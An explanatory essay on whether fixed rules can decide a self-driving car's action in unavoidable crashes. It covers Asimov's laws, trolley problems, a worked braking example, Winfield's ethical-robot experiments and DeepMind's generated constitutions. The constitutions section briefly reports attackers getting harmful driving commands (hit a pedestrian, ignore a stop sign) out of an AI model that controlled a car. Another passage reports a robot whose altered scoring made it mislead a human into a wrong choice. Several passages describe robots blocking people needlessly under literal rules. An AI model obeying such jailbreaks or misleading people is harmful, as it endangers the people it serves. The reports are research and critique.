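# Can fixed behavioural rules guide a robot when harm is unavoidable? The case of self-driving cars

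## Robot rules and crashes that cannot be avoided

Robot rules are instructions, written in advance, that govern what a machine may do around people. The idea became famous through science fiction and is now used in engineering, above all in the software of self-driving cars, which share the road with people who may move unpredictably. A car can usually follow a rule such as "do not hit anyone" by driving carefully, but sometimes it will hit someone whatever it does. Philosophers, engineers and regulators disagree about whether a prewritten rule can still determine what the car should do in that situation, and about whether anyone could defend the result.

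### Asimov's Three Laws

The best-known robot rules come from a magazine story, *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), in which manufacturers build three laws into robots' brains. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to stand by while one comes to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

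In *Runaround*, that ranking breaks down. On Mercury, two engineers send a robot they call Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool seventeen miles away. Without the selenium, the equipment that protects them from the sun will fail. Speedy does not come back, and the engineers find it running in circles around the pool.

One of the engineers worked out that each law acted on the robot as a force of varying strength. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law. The order to fetch selenium was casual, so the Second Law was weak. Corrosive gas made the ground more dangerous closer to the pool, and at a certain distance the push away from danger equalled the pull of the order. Speedy kept to the circle where the two balanced. The engineers released more gas, but this only moved the circle, and the robot stayed stuck on it. Finally, one of them walked out into lethal sunlight,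 and the First Law overrode the other two laws.

If Speedy had followed the laws as written, it would have gone straight to the pool, because any order, however offhand, outranks self-preservation. Instead, its brain weighed the two laws against each other, which caused the deadlock. Designers of car software face the same choice between ranking rules and weighing them.

*Runaround* was the first of the stories to spell the laws out. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Roger Clarke (1993) treated the whole series as a thought experiment in design and classified the ways the laws fail. Some failures come from how a robot interprets a word. When a human orders a robot to pull a bar "firmly", the robot, which is far stronger than a person, bends the bar and ruins the controls of an experiment. Other failures occur because the laws require a judgement that they do not supply. A robot called Robbie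 plainly does the right thing when he snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor, but he knocks the breath out of her, which is an injury on a literal reading of the laws.

In another story, officials obtain robots without the clause about inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and the rules would then allow it to let the weight fall. By 1985 Asimov had added a law above the other three to protect humanity as a whole. One of the human characters immediately objects that nobody can point to "humanity" or see an injury to it.

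Asimov's stories are not evidence about real machines. He needed laws that would fail in interesting ways, and Clarke quotes his relief at finding "just enough ambiguity" in them for new plots. But engineers read the stories, and Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to them. Clarke analysed the laws because they had circulated so widely among people who design machines.

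### From a written rule to a turn of the wheel

Asimov's laws are hard-coded rules, which are instructions that people fix before use and that the robot applies but does not revise. Such a rule can include quantities that the robot measures during use. For example, "stay below the posted limit" means 30 km/h on one street and 50 km/h on the next, but the rule stays the same. Speedy's strengthened Third Law was also hard-coded, because the makers set the law's strength before they shipped the robot.

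Engineers who train a neural network on recordings of good driving may get a car that slows down near schools, even though none of them wrote a rule about schools. If they hard-code the behaviour instead, people can read the rule, argue about it and test it before the car goes on the road. But the engineers then have to foresee the situation, or word the rule broadly enough to cover situations they did not foresee.

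An automated car applies its rules inside a loop of four steps, which it repeats many times a second.

1. Perceiving: cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply signals, and software turns them into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed.
2. Predicting: the software extends that list a few seconds into the future. The cyclist will probably go straight on; the person at the kerb might step out.
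3. Planning: the software generates possible paths for the car, compares them and selects one.
4. Controlling: the software converts the path into a steering angle and an amount of braking or acceleration.

Hard-coded rules about harm mostly apply in the planning step, where the planner's only information about the street is the list of objects from the perception software. If that software has labelled a pedestrian as a drifting plastic bag, even the best possible rule about pedestrians has no effect. Some newer systems use a single network trained to do several of the steps at once. In these systems, a hard-coded rule can serve as a check on the path that the network proposes.

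### Unavoidable collisions and dilemmas

A collision is unavoidable when no braking or steering the car can physically perform would prevent every impact. Whether a collision meets this definition depends heavily on the moment at which it is assessed.

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California. The child was crossing mid-block in a school zone, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (roughly 27 to 10 km/h) before contact. Waymo reported minor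 injuries.

If that version is right, the collision may well have been unavoidable by the time the child came into view. Five days after the crash, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution before that point. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists an elementary school within two blocks, normal drop-off hours, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. A slower car might have had room to stop. A company can therefore be right that nothing would have prevented a crash in its last second, even when a regulator is right that the car should have been going slower beforehand.

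The Santa Monica car then braked, which was hardly controversial because it had no passenger to hurt and it is difficult to see who else the braking could have endangered. A dilemma arises only when harm is unavoidable and the robot can still choose who or what suffers it.

Philosophers have been inventing such dilemmas for decades. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot thought the driver should steer towards the one man, because the driver has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one, cannot keep both, and should therefore do the least injury possible.

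Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander next to the switch. Unlike the driver, who would kill five people by doing nothing, the bystander would only let them die. Thomson held that the bystander may still turn the trolley, killing one person to save five. That makes it hard to explain why a surgeon may not kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients.

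The philosopher Jason Millar adapted the puzzle for cars in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), an article on the robotics news site Robohub. A self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger.

Drivers never have the certainty about outcomes that people in these stories have. Foot pointed out that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold at the side of the tunnel and survive. There is a separate dispute about whether judgements about trolleys apply to cars at all.

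Most of the rules that people propose for such cases draw on two traditions in ethics. In consequentialist ethics, only results matter, so the right action is the one with the best, or least bad, outcome. In deontological ethics, duties and rights forbid some actions even when those actions would lead to a better outcome. The two traditions often agree. A consequentialist who counts deaths will steer the tram towards the one man, and Foot reaches the same conclusion by appealing to duties, but the traditions tend to disagree about the surgeon.

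### The ten-metre example

Trolley stories leave out speed, distance and time, which make up most of the information available to a car's planning software. The following invented example includes them, using plausible round numbers for a dry road.

A car with one passenger is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.89 metres per second. A pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. The car needs 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², meaning that it loses 8 metres per second of speed in every second. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers while reacting plus the distance it covers while braking:

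$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.89 \times 0.2 + \frac{13.89^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 2.78 + 12.06 \approx 14.8 \text{ m}$$

That is nearly five metres too many. By the time the brakes bite, the car has used up 2.78 of its 10 metres, which leaves 7.22 metres for slowing down. The speed on reaching the pedestrian is then

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{13.89^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 7.22} \approx 8.8 \text{ m/s} \approx 32 \text{ km/h}$$

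About 0.84 seconds pass between the pedestrian's first step off the kerb and the impact. A human driver who took a second to react would hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h, before braking. Braking in lane does not prevent the impact, but it removes about 60 per cent of the car's kinetic energy.

The car can also steer, and there is something solid on either side.

| Action | What the car hits | Person chiefly at risk |
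|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | The pedestrian, at about 32 km/h | The pedestrian |
| Swerve left | An oncoming car | That car's one occupant |
| Swerve right | A wall | The passenger |

The example is simplified. It assumes that either swerve would miss the pedestrian, but with the same grip it uses for braking, the car could move only about a metre sideways before reaching them, which is barely enough. Swerving also leaves the tyres less grip for braking, so the car would slow down less than if it braked in a straight line. A crash with the oncoming car would put the passenger in some danger too. The example has one main victim for each action so that the choice cannot be settled by counting victims, which is how most people settle the tram case.

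The collision becomes unavoidable only when the pedestrian steps out. At 40 km/h, the same car with the same reaction time and brakes would stop in 9.9 metres, a few centimetres short of the pedestrian. A rule limiting speed near parked vehicles and schools would probably prevent more injuries than any rule about whom to hit. But no speed rule will prevent every unavoidable collision, because people can always step out within the car's stopping distance.

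At 50 km/h, the car has three possible actions and less than a second to carry one out. Asimov's First Law, read literally, forbids all three. Why do rules that look sensible individually conflict in cases like this? How should anyone measure the harm when one action hits and injures a pedestrian at 32 km/h and another drives a passenger into a wall? If people rank the rules by importance beforehand, does the ranking determine which way the car should go?

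## When every option breaks a rule

The First Law forbids all three actions in the ten-metre example, but the car will still do something. Even carrying straight on is an action, and a worse one than braking. Engineers who want to repair the law first need to know how it failed, because different failures need different repairs. Prewritten rules can conflict with each other, a single rule can conflict with itself, and a rule can give no instruction or an absurd one.

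### Clashes and gaps

Suppose the oncoming lane in the ten-metre example is empty, but a solid line separates it from the car's own lane. "Do not hit anyone" requires the car to swerve left, but "do not cross a solid line" forbids it. Few people would hesitate to cross the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives an equally easy case from Plato, in which someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. The duty to protect people overrides the duty to return the weapon. Ranking the rules beforehand would settle many such conflicts.

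Checking a list of rules for consistency will not reveal such clashes. The philosopher Ruth Marcus called a set of rules consistent if people could obey all of them in all circumstances in some possible world. Traffic rules meet this definition, because a car could obey every one in a world of empty roads. An engineer needs to know whether the car can obey them all in every situation it might meet on real roads, and it cannot if pedestrians can step out within its stopping distance.

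A rule that clashes with itself is harder to repair. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Giving her duty to protect her children top priority does not help her choose, because she owes the same duty to each child. The original ten-metre example has the same problem. "Do not injure anyone" applies equally to the pedestrian, the passenger and the other car's occupant, and the car cannot avoid injuring at least one of them. Their injuries would probably differ in severity, which makes the choice less stark than Sophie's, but the rule as worded does not distinguish between minor and serious injuries.

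Rules can also fail when serious harm is avoidable. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, rewrote Asimov's laws with "automated vehicle" in place of "robot" and read them literally. A car that must never harm a human could not brake suddenly, even to avoid a collision, because sudden braking can give its occupants whiplash. Strictly, this is another case of a rule conflicting with itself, but the right choice is obvious to people, and the law fails to produce it only because it doesn't distinguish degrees of harm. The car might also refuse to leave the driveway, since entering traffic carries some risk of injuring someone. Staying there would fully satisfy the law but make the car useless.

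Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, had a similar problem when they programmed the law into a simulated robot that had to keep a simulated person from walking into lava. The robot could tell only which way the person was facing and how close the lava was, so it also blocked a person whose route ran safely past the edge. Blocking someone unnecessarily does not violate the First Law, and Alvarez and colleagues point out that a robot could comply with it by never letting its owners leave the house.

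Those failures are fairly easy to spot, but Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe one that surprised the programmers. The programmers were working on software for a smart home that could turn on the lights and start an evacuation. The software followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits some actions with bad side effects but never allows a bad effect to be the means to a good one. The programmers gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10.

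Then they simulated a fire at night. People needed light to find their way out, so turning the lights on, which counted as a bad effect, became the means to the good effect of keeping people safe. The software ruled out the evacuation, although the total value of the outcome was +9. When Dennis and Fisher first presented the software, its developers could not agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher doubt that people who approved the values beforehand would have noticed the problem. They are probably right, since each value looks reasonable by itself.

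Goodall thought it "somewhat futile" to keep adding exceptions to the rules, because cars will still meet freak accidents and new road designs. Goodall's fallback for cases where the rules conflict or do not apply is that the car should "brake and evade". This is sensible in most unforeseen cases, but it can still determine who is hit. In the ten-metre example, the car could evade only by steering into an oncoming vehicle or a wall. If "evade" means moving only into free space, the car can only brake, and it hits the pedestrian.

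### Do the duties contradict each other?

Some philosophers think that conflicts like these expose a contradiction in the idea of a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument formally, and the argument fits the ten-metre example. Let *A* be sparing the pedestrian and *B* be sparing everyone inside a car. Let *O* mean "the car ought to" and *C* mean "the car can".

1. The car ought to spare the pedestrian: $OA$.
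2. The car ought to spare everyone inside a car: $OB$.
3. If it ought to do each, it ought to do both: $(OA \land OB) \rightarrow O(A \land B)$.
4. Whatever it ought to do, it can do: $OX \rightarrow CX$, for any action $X$.
5. It cannot do both: $\neg C(A \land B)$.

The first three lines imply that the car ought to do both, $O(A \land B)$. Line 4 then implies that it can do both, which contradicts line 5. Avoiding the contradiction means giving up at least one line. In the ten-metre example, line 5 is a physical fact, so the dispute is about the other four.

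Bernard Williams rejected line 3, which philosophers call agglomeration, in a 1965 essay. On his view, the car has a duty to the pedestrian and a duty to the people in cars, but no duty to fulfil both, which is impossible. A robot built this way would record the two duties separately. It would have an accurate record of the duty it failed to carry out, which matters for what the victim is still owed. But its planner has to output one path, and the robot would have no instruction about which duty to carry out.

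Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, objects that Williams goes too far in rejecting the principle that two duties imply a duty to do both. A car that ought to slow down and ought to keep its lane surely ought to do both. Beirlaen would combine duties only when the agent can carry them out together. A robot could apply this condition without much difficulty, because its planner already has to work out which actions are physically possible. But the condition gives the robot no guidance when it cannot carry out both duties.

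Giving up line 3 may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another argument that does not combine the duties. The car can spare everyone inside a car only by braking in lane, which means hitting the pedestrian. If a duty to do something brings with it a duty to do whatever that inevitably involves, then the car ought to hit the pedestrian, whom it also ought to spare. According to the entry, the principles behind this argument are harder to reject than agglomeration. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reply that a duty to do something is not a duty to do everything it involves. They seem to have a point here, because it is very odd to infer from a duty to protect passengers that the car ought to hit the pedestrian.

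W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in the 1930s, would have disputed the first two lines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross (1877—1971)* describes his system of "prima facie duties" as still controversial. A prima facie duty always counts for something, but a weightier duty can override it, and then only the weightier one binds. So the car has two considerations to weigh but only one actual duty. Ross did not think a permanent ranking of duties could settle the outcome. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but keeping an important promise can matter more than preventing a trivial harm.

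A robot that followed Ross would have to weigh its duties in each case. People could write the duties down beforehand, but they would also have to program or train the weighing, which would decide what the robot did. Asimov's robot Speedy in effect weighed its rules against each other, and it ran in circles when they balanced.

The logician John Horty treats rules as defaults, which hold unless something defeats them. "Birds fly" is a default, and penguins are an exception. Programmers have known how to write rules like this for decades, but somebody has to list the exceptions and decide which defaults defeat which, so Goodall's worry about endless exceptions still applies. When two defaults conflict and neither defeats the other, Horty's logic produces two acceptable sets of conclusions. One can then say either that the agent ought to do each act but not both together, which is close to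 Williams's position, or that it ought only to do one or the other.

People who deny that there are real dilemmas usually prefer to say that the agent is required only to do one or the other. If two swimmers are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, few people would say the rescuer did wrong by saving either. This requirement looks the easiest to build into a robot, because the robot can satisfy it. But the robot needs some way to choose, and roboticists in Bristol found out what happens without one.

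### One robot and two people to save

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used small wheeled robots in an arena 220 by 180 centimetres. They named one robot A, after Asimov, and used another, H, to stand in for a human. The arena contained a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, which A could detect but H could not. H drove straight towards it.

Every half second, A's software simulated the next ten seconds for about 30 possible moves. It estimated how dangerous each move would be for A and for H. Winfield and colleagues explained the scoring with a simplified case of four moves, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

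| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

Under the action-selection rule, if the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot took an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it took an action that left the human in the least danger. In the table, the human's danger depends on what the robot does, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and causes a collision.

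That rule deals with clashes between the First Law's ban on injury and its ban on inaction. The robot may bump into someone to keep them from falling into a hole, because it compares outcomes and does not treat injury as forbidden. Winfield later described such a robot's ethics as consequentialist in Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, and thought a robot that followed duties would be much harder to build.

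With one H in the arena, the rule worked every time. A left its route and drove into H's path, H's obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole, and A returned to its route. Then the researchers added a second stand-in, H2. H and H2 headed for the hole from the same distance. Winfield reported in a Robohub article, *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), that over 33 runs A saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14.

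In 42 per cent of runs, A saved nobody, although it had time to save one. The researchers saw in the videos that A set off towards one H, turned almost immediately towards the other, and ran out of time to reach either. The rule required A to choose an action that was least unsafe for the human, but it gave no basis for choosing between two humans in equal danger. Tiny changes in position could then change which rescue scored higher at the next half-second update.

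In their workshop slides, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) attribute the robot's indecision to its being "in effect, memoryless". Each update started afresh, with no record that A had already set off towards one H. With only one H, this had been an advantage, because every new simulation corrected the errors of the last. Even the successes with two Hs depended on luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so sometimes A detected one H's danger early and got a head start.

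Making the robot remember its first choice and stick to it would presumably stop the dithering. Winfield and colleagues called this "just as bad", but did not report a trial of it. The robot would try to save whichever person its tracking system happened to flag first, and that order has no moral importance. It might also keep heading for that person even after they had turned away from the hole and no longer needed help.

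"Just as bad" still seems too harsh. A robot that arbitrarily saves one person does better than one that saves nobody, and tossing a coin would do about as well without favouring anyone. The researchers deliberately left out a tie-break because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose it. That is reasonable, but leaving the choice open did not make the robot neutral and led to the worst available result in 14 runs.

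A programmer can also write a tie-break without meaning to. In one simulation by Alvarez and colleagues, two people approached the lava and the robot went first to whoever was closer to it. If they were equally close, the robot saved the person the program had checked last, so the order of the program's list decided who was saved.

In the ten-metre example, a planner that recalculated ten times a second would make about six decisions between the end of its reaction time and the impact. If swerving left and swerving right scored almost the same, it could alternate between them and steer almost straight at the pedestrian. So a car's planner needs to give some weight to its earlier decisions, however its designers rank the victims.

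In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) extended the work to humanoid robots and all three of Asimov's laws. They added separate software, the Ethical Layer, which simulated the robot's options and could override its ordinary controls. Across four experiments, the robot avoided a dangerous spot when it had no orders, but went there when the human stand-in ordered it to. It also blocked the stand-in from walking into danger, both when it had no orders and when it had been ordered to go elsewhere, and in the second case it carried out the order afterwards.

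The Ethical Layer also guarded against needless switching by enforcing the best option only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best for desirability. The experiments used only one human stand-in, so they didn't test whether this safeguard would stop a robot dithering between two people. If two people were in equal danger, the two best options would probably score within 0.2 of each other, and the layer would enforce neither. The robot might then carry on with its errand while both people fell into the hole.

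Similar experiments showed that the ethical rule is only a small part of such a robot's software. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) programmed a robot to steer a human stand-in towards the correct button in a guessing game. They then changed the one line of code that scored outcomes. When it counted only the robot's own reward, the robot rushed to the correct button itself. When they reversed the sign of the human's score, the robot directed the human to the wrong button. A short, explicit rule is as easy for people to change as it is to inspect.

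### Constitutions for robots

Google DeepMind has taken a very different approach to writing rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models write rules in bulk from pictures of dangerous situations. The resulting list, which they call a constitution, goes into the prompt of the model that judges what the robot may do.

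The process began with video frames of ordinary homes and offices. An AI model suggested a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it to the frame. The AI model then wrote good and bad instructions for the altered scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule reads "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The software built a constitution from thousands of these rules, adding a rule only if it was not already covered and created no ethical conflict.

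A model then generated a situation in which following a rule would lead to a bad outcome, wrote an amendment to deal with it, and repeated the process. For the First Law, it described a robot surgeon that cannot operate because the first cut would injure the patient. The amendment let the robot minimise harm when it could not avoid it altogether.

To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built a benchmark called ASIMOV from the altered images, injury reports from American hospitals and invented dilemmas. Most questions are about whether an instruction is undesirable or breaks the constitution, and the score is the percentage of answers that agree with human judgements. The researchers tested each constitution twice. In the second run, they told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution, so that any remaining good judgement would have to come from the written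 rules.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32, five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

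The best average was 84.3 per cent, far above the model's 58.6 per cent with no rules. Most of that gap comes from the reversed runs. In normal use the best constitution added only about four points, and the model without rules was at a disadvantage because it was asked a vaguer question. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent in normal use. It gives hardly any guidance, so nearly all of the judgement must have come from the model. Long constitutions seem to matter more as a safeguard against a model whose own values have gone wrong.

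Amendments improved the 32 generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse. The winning constitution was about 298,000 characters long. Few people would read that much text closely before approving it, and a model takes longer to answer with it in the prompt.

Generating rules from examples eases the problem of gaps, because software can generate far more situations than a committee can think of. But a model can still read the rules too literally. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a problem because its constitution protected fragile items. Another generated rule told robots not to touch door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution will cover every case, and they want models to interpret the rules with common sense. This makes the system more flexible, but people can no longer tell from the rules alone what the robot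 will do.

Later tests suggest that models also have trouble with rules about physical limits, such as how much force a particular robot may use. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder benchmark from DeepMind. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model in those tests broke such constraints at least 30 per cent of the time. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now more than a year old. Google has since added a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 release of July 2026. DeepMind relies on separate low-level systems, rather than written rules, to stop a robot from hitting things, and the model can trigger these systems when needed (*Gemini Robotics 1.5*, 2025).

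Constitutions help much less when rules conflict. The merging step is meant to keep conflicting rules out, but Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting and resolving conflicts within a finished constitution to future work. They ran one test on driving, using seven commands that attackers had got from an AI model controlling a car, such as hitting a pedestrian or ignoring a stop sign. Several constitutions caught all seven, but so did the model with no constitution once the researchers had prompted it to reason step by step and ignore claims that the situation was not real. In all seven cases, the car could stay safe by refusing the command.

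In the ten-metre example, braking in lane breaks the constitution, and so does each swerve. A check that can only veto actions would reject all three and leave the planning software with no permitted action. The amended First Law is more useful because it requires the car to minimise harm, which is an instruction it can follow in a crash. But to follow it, the car needs a way to compare one person's injuries with another's, which the amendment does not provide.

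## Measuring the loss

To minimise harm, a car's software has to give each available action a loss, which is a number or ranking for how bad the outcome would be, in harm done or in rules broken. Goodall wrote the basic calculation as

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

where $X$ is one path the car could take, each $x$ is a possible outcome of that path, $P$ is the probability of the outcome and $s$ is its severity. The car multiplies severity by probability, adds up the results and takes the path with the smallest sum. Goodall thought that the outcomes and probabilities were the harder part technically, and that severity was the harder part morally. People have proposed very different ways to measure severity, and in the ten-metre example they put different people in danger.

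### Speed, energy and injury

Energy is the easiest measure of loss to calculate. Suppose the car weighs 1,500 kg and the pedestrian 75 kg, and the impact at 32 km/h carries the pedestrian along with the car. The car loses about 5.4 kilojoules of kinetic energy and the pedestrian gains about 2.6, a total change of 8. If the car hit the wall at the same speed and stopped dead, it would lose all 58 kilojoules. On this measure the wall is about seven times worse, even though the passenger has a seat belt, an airbag and a bonnet that crumples, while the pedestrian has no protection. Energy is a fair guide to which of two pedestrian impacts is worse, but a poor one for comparing harm to a pedestrian with harm to a passenger.

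Injury-risk curves avoid this problem because researchers fit them to records of real crashes. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over. Severe crashes were too common in their databases, so they weighted the cases to match national figures. Their formula for the probability of a serious or fatal injury is

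$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$$z = -0.460 + 0.091\,v + 0.039\,h - 0.119\,m + 0.029\,A + 0.002\,v h$$

Here $v$ is the impact speed in km/h, $h$ is the height of the bonnet's front edge in centimetres, $m$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and $A$ is the pedestrian's age. Each enters the formula as the difference from its sample average (42.79 km/h, 85.25 cm, 0.59 and 42.42 years), so only the first two terms matter for an average pedestrian and vehicle. At 32 km/h, $v$ is −10.79, $z$ is −1.44 and the risk is about 19 per cent. The risk is about 55 per cent at 50 km/h, the speed at which the slower human driver would hit the pedestrian.

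*Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary by IIHS, the insurers' research institute that did the study, gives examples of each injury category. At 20 mph (32 km/h), a pedestrian has a 46 per cent chance of at least a moderate injury, such as a concussion, an 18 per cent chance of a serious one, such as a broken bone that pierces the skin, and a 1 per cent chance of dying. At 35 mph (56 km/h), where the car has only three times as much energy, those figures rise to 86, 67 and 19 per cent.

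The risk of injury also depends on the vehicle's shape. At 27 mph, a car of median height has a 30 per cent chance of seriously injuring the pedestrian, and a pickup of median height has a 62 per cent chance. Designers can allow for this fairly easily because they know the vehicle's height, though they are less likely to know the pedestrian's age.

### Putting injuries on one scale

A planner that compares a probable broken leg with a possible death also needs to know how much worse death is. FMCSA's *Crash Costs Methodology 2025 Update* (2026), from the US regulator of trucks and buses, sets out the two scales in common use. American police reports use letters, from K for a fatal crash to O for one that only damages property. The medical scale, MAIS, grades a person by their worst injury:

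| MAIS level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No injury |
| 1 | Minor |
| 2 | Moderate |
| 3 | Serious |
| 4 | Severe |
| 5 | Critical |
| 6 | Maximum (fatal) |

These numbers only rank injuries by severity. Two serious injuries are not necessarily equal to one fatal one, so a planner cannot sensibly add levels together. US regulators instead convert each level into money, and the resulting steps are very uneven. For example, they have costed a critical injury at about eight times a serious one.

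FMCSA counts both economic costs, such as medical care, and lost quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as one, and a year with a disability counts as less. For deaths, the US Department of Transportation (2021) publishes an official value of a statistical life, which is now $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. This value reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

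In the ten-metre example, braking from 50 km/h to 32 km/h cuts the pedestrian's risk of death from about 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. At $14.2 million a death, that reduces the expected loss from about $1.4 million to about $140,000, not counting injuries. The car should clearly brake even without this calculation, but putting a price on death makes it possible to compare the risk to the pedestrian with a different kind of harm, such as damage to a building.

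Measuring loss in money also counts things that most people would want to leave out. Goodall points out that a car minimising insurance costs would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. A designer can, and probably should, ignore property damage whenever someone is at risk. Life-years are harder to handle. According to Monfort and Mueller's formula, an 80-year-old has a 41 per cent risk of serious injury at 32 km/h, compared with 11 per cent for a 20-year-old. A car that counts injuries will therefore take more care to avoid the older person, but one that counts years of life may take less, because the older person has fewer years to lose. Some proposed rules would forbid a car to weigh age at all, which would also prevent it from using the full injury formula.

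### Harm compared with what?

All of these measures depend only on how people end up. But suppose the car swerves right to save the pedestrian and breaks the passenger's leg. The passenger could reasonably complain that they were safe until the car turned towards the wall. Philosophers have tried to account for this complaint by defining harm comparatively, so that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it.

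Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, expressed that definition mathematically, using a medical example. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way, 80 per cent survive, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived, whereas 10 per cent of patients given Treatment 2 die from it when they would have lived untreated (half of the 20 per cent it kills).

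To calculate harm, they choose a default action, such as giving no treatment, and work out how much better off the person would have been under it. If the person would have been no better off, the harm is zero. The software then maximises

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

where $U$ is the ordinary value of the outcome, $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ sets how averse the software is to causing harm. When $\lambda$ is zero, only outcomes matter. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a somewhat lower dose could cut harm by 90 per cent and lose only 2 per cent of the benefit.

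They developed the formula for one person, but a designer could add up the results for several. Take some invented risks of serious injury for the ten-metre example: 0.30 for the pedestrian if the car brakes in lane, 0.20 for the passenger if it swerves right, and 0.14 each for the passenger and the other car's occupant if it swerves left. Let braking be the default, and count each serious injury as a loss of one. The losses are then

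- brake: $0.30$
- swerve left: $0.28 + 0.28\lambda$
- swerve right: $0.20 + 0.20\lambda$

If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the car swerves right. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the car brakes and hits the pedestrian, because an injury it causes then has more than 1.5 times the weight of an injury it prevents. Someone therefore has to choose a specific weight for the passenger's complaint.

The choice of default matters at least as much. By definition, the default action never causes harm, so a car that brakes in lane and breaks the pedestrian's leg has harmed nobody, which seems wrong. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) makes the same objection with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. The doctor did the right thing but still harmed the patient. A designer could pick another default,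 such as driving past at 40 km/h, slow enough to have stopped in time. But then every option open to the car at 50 km/h harms someone, and the comparison no longer favours braking.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes them to be worse off than some alternative outcome. In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the amount of harm is

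$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d, u') - u\big)$$

where $u$ is how well off the person ends up, $u'$ is how well off they are in the alternative and $d$ is the default level. The software takes the alternative that gives the largest result.

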